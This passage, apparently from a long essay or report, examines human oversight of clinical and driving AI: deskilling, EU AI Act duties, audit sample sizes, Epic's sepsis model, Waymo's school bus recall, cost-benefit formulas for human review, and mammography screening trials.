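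The two studies also tested different situations. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish study is closer to the position of a doctor who has to overrule a system, because she needs her skill while she is using the system regularly. But neither study tested whether doctors could catch the AI's mistakes.

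The American College of Physicians treats deskilling as both an ethical and an educational issue, according to epocrates, because patients suffer when doctors can no longer recognize a system's mistakes. A clinic can check for deskilling fairly cheaply by switching the AI off on some days and comparing each doctor's detection rate with her earlier rate. Those days would also give her practice, much as Bainbridge recommended for plant operators in 1983.

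### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act divides the duty of oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the current text of the law, the supplier must build the system so that the people overseeing it can do five things:

1. understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
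2. stay aware of automation bias;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. interrupt it so that it stops in a safe state.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the user of a system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the hospital has reason to think that the system endangers people's health, safety or rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the authorities.

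The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly, although suppliers and users of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that buys a mammogram reader in 2027 could therefore use it for years without either article applying. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, a Commission proposal from December 2025 would apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

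The two articles cover information, skill and authority fairly well, but they do not mention time or protection for staff who disagree. The word "support" could include both, but a hospital could also take it to mean a help desk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many organisations point to an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Such a chart shows who is responsible, but not how many cases that person has to review in an hour.

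The duty to keep people aware of automation bias is also weak. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on suppliers and does not properly address the design and working conditions that cause the bias. The experiments on missed AI errors support this, since even physicians with AI training followed wrong advice. In a survey cited by Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) in *The EU AI Act*, only 26% of hospital representatives felt prepared for the law as it stands.

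The United States has no general law that requires a doctor to review an AI's output. State boards license doctors and can discipline them for negligent care, and patients can sue them for malpractice, whether or not software contributed to the mistake. The Federation of State Medical Boards has advised those boards that doctors are responsible for their use of AI.

A 2016 federal law exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, provided they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The law doesn't require clinicians to carry out that review. Federal rules do require private plans under Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, to have a physician or another suitable professional review any denial on medical grounds before issuing it. The American Medical Association says the framework it published in August 2026 calls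 on physicians to guide the safe use of AI, but the framework is professional guidance, not law.

### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can make matters worse. In his view, people mostly cannot do what the policies require, because they fail to spot an algorithm's errors and often override it when it is right. The policies also give governments an excuse to use algorithms that would otherwise look too unreliable, because somebody is supposedly checking them. Green wants agencies to show in advance that an algorithm is suitable for the task and that the planned oversight works in practice. The public should then have a say before the agency adopts it.

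A weak check can still be better than none. In the children's emergency department, for example, doctors removed most of the unsupported statements from the AI's drafts. Green could accept this objection, because it rests on the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. The drawbacks of his proposal are that a small hospital can't easily run a trial of its own reviewers and that the results may be out of date once the supplier changes the model. But he is still right that if a system is safe only because people will catch its mistakes, somebody should find out whether they do before relying on them.

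In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. That part protects the passengers, whereas the operator protects the company and its technology by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in Tempe and not Uber, but she is only a partial example because she had been looking away from the road.

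Doctors share some of Elish's worry. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British doctor who signs treatment orders asks how much of the blame for wrong AI advice should fall on the developers. Physicians interviewed for *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* accept that they remain accountable even for systems they do not fully control. A trainee doctor in the German study *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* would consider sharing responsibility only if a manufacturer guaranteed the system's accuracy and accepted legal liability for it.

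One argument for holding the doctor responsible anyway is that people take more care when they expect to answer for their mistakes. Another is that an injured patient needs someone to turn to, and patients in the prostate study consistently wanted an identifiable human decision-maker. Both are good reasons to hold a doctor responsible for what she could have done, but they do not justify blaming her for a fault she had no way of seeing, as with the sepsis model's missed cases.

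The five conditions are a fair basis for dividing blame. If a doctor had the information, skill, time and authority to catch an error and nothing to fear from speaking up, the failure is largely hers. Her employer should answer for the result if it allowed her only a second per case, and the supplier should if it concealed how often the system fails. Dividing blame this way would be harder for a court than blaming whoever signed, but it would put pressure on the people who can change the conditions.

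### Reasons besides accuracy

All of this assumes that people are there to catch errors, but an August 2026 essay in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal, questions how useful they will be for that. According to Medical Economics, the essay argues that within a few years AI could deliver better care than physicians, even those who use AI, and that physician oversight might make the results worse. Some of its evidence comes from simulated examinations, which don't require persuading a frightened patient to take a drug. But the cardiologists who overruled correct diagnoses of aortic stenosis show how a reviewer can lower a system's accuracy.

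John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, disagrees. He told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians have to be in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. His argument relies on what patients want, so it could hold even if the model were more accurate than a physician.

In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn lawmakers against the "MABA-MABA trap", named after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they add a person to fix a weakness in an algorithm and assume that the combination will automatically have the strengths of both. They advise lawmakers to decide first what the person is for, and they distinguish nine roles. The medical examples in the table are illustrations.

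| Role | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Catch errors, bias and unusual cases | A radiologist recognises that a suspicious shadow is an old scar |
| Resilience | Cope when the system breaks down | Staff read scans unaided during an outage |
| Justificatory | Make a decision more legitimate by giving reasons | A doctor explains why a biopsy is needed |
| Dignitary | Treat the person affected as more than a set of data | A patient puts her case to someone before an insurer refuses treatment |
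| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | The doctor who decided faces the patient or the licensing board |
| Stand-in | Represent human values, or show that somebody has acted | A named doctor sits on the panel that approves the software |
| Friction | Slow the process down | Surgery needs a second signature |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job for a person | A contract guarantees a human reader in every session |
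| Interface | Help people use the system | A nurse helps a patient answer a chatbot's questions |

What a person needs depends on her role. An insurer's doctor who hears patients' objections needs time and the power to change the decision, but she may not need to diagnose better than the software. A second signature can be useful even if the signer always agrees, because the delay gives the patient time to reconsider. A 1.2-second sign-off does almost nothing for the patient in either role. Tambone, Campanozzi and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Beyond Automation* that oversight requires more than a person's formal presence, since she also needs competence and the ability to judge independently of the system.

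In an October 2026 commentary, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), physicians Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard base their case for human doctors on accountability. They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some diagnoses, but argue that choosing a treatment has no single correct answer because it means deciding which risks a particular patient should accept. Patients often differ from the people in clinical trials, so good care sometimes departs from the guideline, and someone must answer for the departure. Parsons and Rodman think that a doctor who must answer for the decision and expects to see the patient again weighs the options differently from "a system with nothing to lose".

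They write that the doctor's responsibility is real only if she still reasons about the decision and has a stake in how it turns out. By that standard, the doctors who signed Cigna's batches were not taking responsibility for the decisions.

The claim about stakes is plausible, but the argument doesn't establish that having something to lose makes doctors decide better. It can also make them decide worse, as when they order needless tests to protect themselves from a lawsuit. The accountable party also doesn't have to be a clinician. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues convincingly that responsibility cannot pass to a tool that is incapable of moral choice, but that doesn't rule out a hospital or a manufacturer, which is run by people and can pay compensation, apologise and withdraw a product. However, a company can't easily sit down with a patient and work out what she is willing to risk.

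The JAMA essay and the commentary conflict less than they seem to if diagnosis is separated from the choice of treatment. An AI could make the diagnosis without anyone second-guessing it, and a doctor could decide with the patient what to do about it. The doctor would then need fewer of a radiologist's skills and more time to talk with patients. If the AI correctly finds a slow-growing cancer in a frail 90-year-old woman who does not want an operation, her doctor can decide against surgery without disputing the diagnosis.

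## How do corrections made during use change the system?

When a radiologist overrules an AI's reading of a mammogram, she changes the result for that patient only. The AI will make the same mistake on the next similar one unless somebody reports the correction to the people who build or configure it.

### From one correction to a new release

Suppose an AI flags an old surgical scar as a likely cancer and a radiologist dismisses the flag. Her correction has to pass through six steps before it changes the AI:

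1. The hospital's software saves the image, the AI's score, the radiologist's decision and, ideally, her reason.
2. Somebody finds out who was right, from a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of specialists.
3. Labellers give the image its correct label and look for similar images, because one example rarely changes a model trained on many thousands.
4. The developers retrain the model, or change only its threshold or operating domain if that is enough.
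5. They test the new version on fresh cases, and also on old cases that the previous version got right, in case the change has broken something.
6. The hospital installs the new version and watches its results.

The first step often fails because the hospital holds the records and the developer holds the model. Skipping the second step is more dangerous because the developers then treat every override as correct. The cardiologists who rejected an AI's correct diagnosis of severe aortic stenosis in 81 readings would have supplied 81 wrong labels.

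### Gaps in the record of corrections

Suppose an AI reads 10,000 scans and gets 400 wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of those errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct results.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer accepts | 9,504 | 240 |
| Reviewer overrides | 96 | 160 |

If the hospital saves the final decisions as labels, 336 of them are wrong. A panel that re-examined all 256 overrides would find the 96 that were wrong. But the other 240 errors are scattered among 9,744 accepted results that nobody has questioned. A model trained on these labels learns the old AI's mistakes as correct answers.

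Testing on the same labels hides the problem because it makes the AI look more accurate than it is. The AI was right on 96% of the scans but agrees with 97.4% of the final decisions. The less carefully people review, the closer the agreement rate gets to 100%.

A missed cancer can also stay in the records as a healthy scan for years. Successful treatment distorts the records too. If an alarm prompts a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alarm looks false. In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated this kind of feedback with a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. After they retrained the model once on patients whose care it had influenced, its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged, fell by 9% to 39%.

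A hospital can limit the damage by recording whether the reviewer gave her own answer before she saw the AI's. Her agreement counts as a second opinion if she answered first, but otherwise she may have clicked "accept" only because she was busy. The hospital can also keep accepted results out of the training data until someone has independently checked a sample of them.

### How many cases does an audit need?

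An audit means re-examining a random sample of all cases, including those that nobody questioned. Suppose an AI normally makes errors in 2% of cases and a hospital wants to know if the rate has risen to 4%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (a one-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise (80% power). With p₀ = 0.02 and p₁ = 0.04, the number of cases it needs is approximately

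n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. The formula gives

n = [(0.230 + 0.165) / 0.02]² ≈ 390

Among 390 cases, the hospital should expect about 8 errors if the rate is still 2% and about 16 if it has doubled. It would raise the alarm if it found 13 or more.

At three minutes per case, the 390-case audit takes about 20 hours of an expert's time. Spreading it out makes it easier to staff but delays the result. A service that screens 50,000 women a year and audits 30 cases a week needs 13 weeks to finish. If the error rate doubled at the start of that period, the AI would make about 250 extra errors before the audit was complete.

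Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3% takes about 1,400 cases. Problems in small groups of patients are also hard to detect. If one type of X-ray machine produces 5% of the images, a random sample must include about 7,800 cases to contain 390 from that type, so it is better to sample each type separately. Frequent testing also causes false alarms. A hospital that tests new cases every month at the 5% significance level has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the AI never changes.

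Audits are therefore too slow to be the only safeguard. Simple counts, such as the share of women the AI recalls, take almost no effort and can reveal a large fault within days, as they did for the London team testing Google's mammography AI. But they can't reveal that the AI has started missing more cancers if it still recalls the usual number of women.

Hospitals may have little clinician oversight of AI systems after launch. Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes an unnamed review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. Yesil concludes that oversight disappears once the software goes live. That conclusion is too strong, because a published study can leave out an arrangement that exists.

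### The sepsis model that hospitals tested for themselves

Epic, a leading American supplier of hospital record software, made the sepsis model that Wong and colleagues tested at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, well above the 0.63 that the Michigan team found in 38,455 hospital stays. Epic objected that a hospital has to tune the model before using it. Tuning the threshold could have changed the balance between misses and false alarms, but the AUC does not depend on the threshold. In 2023, Lyons and colleagues reported AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine other hospitals.

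One weakness was that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics. It could therefore raise an alarm about a patient whom a doctor had already begun to treat, and tests that counted such alarms overstated its accuracy. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, found that the model ranked patients with sepsis above those without it 87% of the time when they included predictions from the whole hospital stay. The figure fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It was 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance, for predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful.

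In October 2022, STAT reported that Epic had overhauled its sepsis model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and making the model depend less on antibiotic orders. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. That should help with differences between hospitals, but a hospital whose records misdate sepsis will pass the error on to its version.

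Epic overhauled the model 16 months after the Michigan results appeared and three years after the last hospital stay they covered. No single hospital could have repaired the model, and Epic could not see every hospital's outcomes. The correction depended on researchers who audited the model without being asked and published the results.

### Changes approved in advance

Repairs to medical software can also have to wait for a regulator's review. In the United States, a company normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change to an approved device. This requirement suits a hip implant better than software that its maker could improve every few months. In December 2022, Congress therefore let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The company can later make changes that the plan covers without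 applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance, a plan has three parts. The company first describes the changes it intends to make. It then explains how it will collect data, retrain the system, and test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and in combination.

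For an AI that reads mammograms, a plan might let the company set a new threshold for each model of X-ray machine. The company could promise to test every new threshold on 10,000 local cases and to release it only if the AI still found at least 90% of the known cancers. If the company wanted the AI to read a kind of scan that the plan did not mention, it would have to apply again.

The main advantage is that the company commits to a pass mark before it sees the results. But a plan covers only changes that somebody foresaw, and the test depends on accurate labels. If the labels come from decisions that reviewers accepted without much thought, a new version can pass by repeating the old version's mistakes. A hospital's own rules may also block a change that the regulator allows, as they helped to do in Aberdeen.

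### Waymo's school bus recall

American road-safety law does not require a robotaxi company to ask NHTSA before installing new driving software. The agency usually intervenes only after something has gone wrong.

On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in its recall notice to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The older feature had not caused this behaviour before, so a test of the new predictions alone could easily have missed it. To catch it, the developers would have had to test the whole system on school bus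 encounters that earlier versions had handled correctly.

Waymo's own monitoring found the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a bus and then carried on. In October, its engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and found the cause. A company committee ordered a fix outside the normal release schedule on 30 October. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known case. Waymo could move much faster than Epic because it owns every car and receives data from all of them.

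Waymo decided on a formal recall on 2 December, when every car already had the remedy. Eight days earlier, Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, had asked on NHTSA's behalf whether the company planned a recall. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault.

NHTSA and the Austin school district were also collecting evidence. NHTSA had opened an evaluation in October after a Waymo car passed a stopped bus in Atlanta. Because the cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely already happened. In Austin, the school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Those cameras gave Austin an unusually full record, whereas in a district without them, Waymo's own data may be the only record of a car illegally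 passing a bus.

On 20 November, Austin ISD wrote to Waymo that the company's cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year. The district's lawyers added in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that five of these violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one of the five, the car drove past while a student was still in the road. Waymo had only begun installing the fix on 5 November, so some of the five may have involved cars still running the old software.

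That cannot explain the later violations. In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and then recorded two or three more violations. By mid-January the total was 24. One of these followed the remote agent's wrong answer on 12 January, a mistake the November fix did not address.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 cars to examine whether the remedy was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the federal filing, in which NHTSA says that "a majority" of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

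The rate of incidents could have fallen a good deal after the fix, even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before Waymo finished replacing it, and almost a year then passed before the query opened. If the cars had kept passing buses at the same rate throughout, about four-fifths of the incidents in that period would have come after the fix, allowing for school holidays, so a smaller majority would mean that the rate fell. NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out how much the rate changed.

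Waymo's reply is also weaker than it sounds. The months since March include the summer holidays, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it. Both statements could still be true, because the cars may have done badly over the winter and improved in the spring. To find out whether they did, NHTSA will need the monthly number of incidents per thousand school buses encountered.

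### Pausing or withdrawing a system

While a repair is under way, people can also stop using the system. The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. "They did not agree with our risk assessment," the district's police chief said, according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent fixes were sufficient.

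Waymo defended staying on the road by telling The Independent that its cars have one-twelfth as many crashes that injure pedestrians as human drivers do. If passengers switched to ordinary cars during a pause, children might end up less safe. Human drivers often pass school buses illegally, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 such passes a year. Waymo also told the Reuters reporter Shepardson that it was confident its cars were safer around school buses than people. But it gave no rate per bus encountered, and a good average record is weak evidence about a fault that appears only at school buses.

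Pausing service for more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours, would have cost Waymo fares and left its passengers looking for another ride. Its refusal left children at risk instead. Waymo could have offered a narrower measure, such as keeping its cars away from the district's bus routes at pick-up times, which would have removed most of the danger with much less lost revenue and disruption to passengers.

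Waymo has voluntarily paused some driving in other cases. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, and the company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On 18 May, seven more drove between traffic cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, began installing new software on 16 June and started to resume freeway trips on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

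In the autumn, three Waymo cars entered another construction closure, this time on Highway 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had used them (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). By the end of November, it had recalled all 4,488 of its cars over how they handled closed freeway lanes and police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

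Waymo itself judged in June that its cars were ready to return, and the problem recurred within five months. This time the restriction will stay until the company corrects the faults, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*. An outside body does not lose fares while it waits, so it has less reason to hurry but may also be too cautious. Meanwhile, passengers have slower journeys, and cars that avoid freeways spend more time on streets with pedestrians and cyclists.

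Partly pausing a system can give engineers time to repair it properly. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026, while engineers were still working on the software, according to NHTSA. A failure can also lead to a system's complete withdrawal. In October 2023, a car operated by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in a crash in San Francisco. Cruise then lost its California permits for both carrying passengers and driverless testing, according to the California State Assembly. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in 2024.

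Hospitals can also pause software. In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alarms because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was raising too many false alerts. Such a pause can harm patients whose sepsis only the model would have caught, but there were probably few of them here. In the later Michigan study of 2,552 sepsis cases, the model flagged only 183 (7%) that doctors had not treated with antibiotics in time.

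Pausing an AI system is much harder once it has replaced people. If a service that screens 50,000 women a year uses AI in place of its second reader, switching the AI off creates about 960 extra readings a week. If the service no longer employs enough radiologists to do them, it has to postpone screening, accept a single reader or keep using an AI it no longer trusts.

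## When is a human check worth its cost, and which cases should get one?

A screening service that keeps two human readers for every mammogram can switch its AI off at any time, but most of the second readings don't change the result. Whether they are worth paying for depends on how often the AI is wrong, how reviewers respond to its mistakes and how much harm a mistake causes.

### The break-even error rate

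A simple model needs five numbers:

- e, the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong
- c, the share of those errors that reviewers catch and correct
- f, the share of correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change
- h, the harm from one error, in dollars
- r, the cost of one review

On average, a review removes e × c errors and adds (1 − e) × f new ones. It pays if the harm it prevents is greater than its cost:

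h × [e × c − (1 − e) × f] > r

Dividing by h and solving for e gives the error rate at which review breaks even:

e = (f + r/h) / (c + f)

Suppose reviewers catch half of the AI's errors and wrongly change 1% of its correct outputs. Each error, whether the AI's or a reviewer's, does $10,000 of harm, and a review costs $50. Review breaks even when the AI's error rate is (0.01 + 0.005) / (0.50 + 0.01), or about 2.9%. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, each review prevents $155 of harm on average, for a net gain of $105. If the AI is wrong in only 1% of cases, each review adds $49 of harm on average and costs $50, for a net loss of $99.

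At a 1% error rate, human review would not be worthwhile even if it were free. The break-even error rate for free review is 0.01 / 0.51, or about 2%, and below that reviewers introduce more errors than they fix.

Improving an earlier stage can therefore make a later check harmful. Suppose developers retrain the AI and cut its error rate from 5% to 1%, while the reviewers work as before.

| Per 1,000 cases | Old AI | New AI |
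|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 50 | 10 |
| Errors that reviewers correct | 25 | 5 |
| Errors that reviewers add | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Errors left after review | 34.5 | 14.9 |

Patients are better off with the new AI, but they would do better still without human review, with 10 errors remaining instead of 14.9. The reviewers could not tell this from their own cases. A hospital has to redo the calculation whenever the developer releases a new version.

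Improving the review is another option. In this example, raising the catch rate from 50% to 80% lowers the break-even rate to 1.9%, while cutting false overrides from 1% to 0.1% lowers it to 1.2%. One way to reduce false overrides is to ask for a second opinion before an override takes effect, which adds time only in the few cases where a reviewer disagrees with the system.

### What the formula leaves out

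The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, although a false alarm in screening usually does much less harm than a missed cancer. If a false override does $1,000 of harm and an AI error still does $10,000, the break-even rate falls from 2.9% to about 1.2%. Rare disasters are also easy to miss in an average, so a hospital has to include unlikely but very serious errors when it estimates h.

The catch rate can fall as the AI improves, because the remaining errors tend to be the difficult ones and reviewers who seldom find errors may look less carefully. If the catch rate dropped from 50% to 20%, the break-even rate would rise to about 7%, just as the AI's error rate was falling. Reviewers might also trust a better AI more and override it less, which would bring the break-even rate back down. Measured catch rates vary so widely between tasks that a hospital can't use one from somebody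 else's study.

Reviews have benefits besides correcting the case at hand. They can reveal that an AI is getting worse, and they keep reviewers in practice. Checking a sample is often enough for both. Patients may also want a human decision for reasons unrelated to accuracy.

### Does adding a person improve on the AI?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people performed alone, the AI alone, and the two together. It put the differences on a common scale, Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results.

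| People and AI together, compared with | Difference (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Whichever was better alone, across all experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People alone, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The AI alone, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

For a hospital deciding whether to give its doctors an AI, the relevant comparison is with people alone, and that result is encouraging. If the hospital already has an AI that is better than its doctors and wants to know whether the doctors should check it, the last row is more relevant, because it shows that adding people made the results worse.

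Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on each task. People alone were 55% accurate at spotting fake hotel reviews. With the AI they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI by itself. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, better than either did separately.

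The AI's error rate was 27% in both tasks, but human checks raised accuracy on the birds and lowered it on the hotel reviews, so the error rate alone cannot determine whether a check is worthwhile. To raise accuracy from 73% to 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes. On the hotel reviews, they must have introduced more errors than they corrected.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose between fixed options, as in most diagnosis, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). They did slightly better when the task was to create something, such as a text or an image (+0.19), though that gain was not statistically significant. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

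These results are limited because many participants were students or paid online workers, and the AI systems are now old. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so they do not show whether dividing the work helps.

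Results from medicine are similar. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). The JAMA essay that argues for autonomous medical AI relies partly on this review. One of the essay's four authors runs the medical AI company Curai Health, and another has invested in it and in OpenAI. These financial interests don't affect the review's findings, but the essay goes further than the review, which found that doctors didn't improve accuracy, not that they made it worse.

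Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors evidently failed to use most of what the model could offer, although written cases leave out much of a doctor's work.

Schlicker and colleagues, who ran the experiment with heart sounds and a failing AI, propose two tests of human oversight. People and AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people alone. Their participants failed the first test while the AI was working well and the second once it had deteriorated. A hospital should decide which test matters before it starts measuring. The first suits an AI that could work by itself, and the second a check meant to protect patients if the AI fails.

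Comparisons with an AI working alone don't make sense when the AI cannot do the whole job. In a colonoscopy trial of 685 patients that Sánchez describes, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of examinations when software marked suspicious spots, compared with 40.4% without it. The software cannot steer the camera, so the useful comparison is between doctors with and without it.

### Sending a case to whoever is likelier to get it right

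Reviewing everything and reviewing nothing are not the only options. Deferral is a rule by which the system passes some cases to a person and decides the rest. Let p_AI be the chance that the AI gets a particular case wrong, and p_H the chance that a person would. Leaving the case to the AI has an expected cost of h × p_AI. Giving it to a person costs h × p_H plus r for the person's time. The person should therefore decide when

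p_AI − p_H > r/h

If a human reading costs $50 and each error does $10,000 of harm, the reading is worth its cost only when the AI's chance of error exceeds the person's by more than half a percentage point. The table applies this rule to three invented mammograms.

| Mammogram | AI's chance of error | Radiologist's chance of error | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, nothing unusual | 1% | 2% | AI |
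| Scar from an earlier operation | 8% | 3% | Radiologist |
| Very dense tissue | 15% | 16% | AI |

An AI that reads mammograms is most likely to be wrong where breast tissue is dense, so a rule that sent a radiologist the AI's least certain cases would start with those. The radiologist would do no better on them, and a woman with dense tissue would probably benefit more from another kind of scan than from another look at the same image.

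The two chances are hard to estimate for each case. CoDoC, a system Google researchers published in 2023, learned from past cases when to rely on an AI's score and when to defer to a clinician. On British mammograms, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual two readers, missed the same share of cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by 66%. The researchers tested it on past records, though, and a rule learned this way can become outdated when the AI or the staff change.

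More recent studies have often divided the work between humans and AI more simply. Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader in Britain with Google's newer mammography AI. Reading time fell by 32% and the number of cancers detected rose by 17.7%. This simulation too used past cases, so it could not show how radiologists would behave if they knew the second reader was an AI.

The deferral rule uses the error rate of a person who has not seen the AI's answer. Once she has seen it, her errors depend partly on the AI's. Suppose an AI is wrong in 4% of cases and a radiologist in 10%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.4% of cases. If she sees the AI's answers first and accepts half of its errors, both are wrong in 2%, five times as many. Even if she does not see the AI's answers, their errors are not fully independent, because a faint tumour is hard for both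 to detect.

Screening studies differ in whether they show radiologists the AI's results. In ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, radiologists did not see them. If the AI's score was above a set limit, the examination went to a consensus meeting even when no radiologist had flagged it. This preserves an independent second opinion but takes up meeting time. The large Swedish trial MASAI showed radiologists the AI's marks, which can help them find a tumour they would have overlooked but makes their opinion less independent.

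### The Swedish trial of single and double reading

The MASAI trial enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022 and randomly assigned 53,043 to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to the standard two readers, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. In the AI-supported group, software called Transpara graded each examination's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations graded 1 to 9, and two read those graded 10. Transpara also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

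The saving follows almost directly from giving two readings to women in grade 10 and one to everyone else. If a tenth of women are in grade 10, 1,000 women need 900 + 2 × 100 = 1,100 readings, which is 45% fewer than the 2,000 needed when everyone gets two. The measured reduction was 44.2%.

An early analysis of 80,033 women was mainly a safety check. Radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI support and 2.0% without it, and 1.5% in both groups had a false alarm. They found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The full results confirmed the increase. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), the follow-up, added interval cancers, which are found between screenings.

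| | With AI support | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
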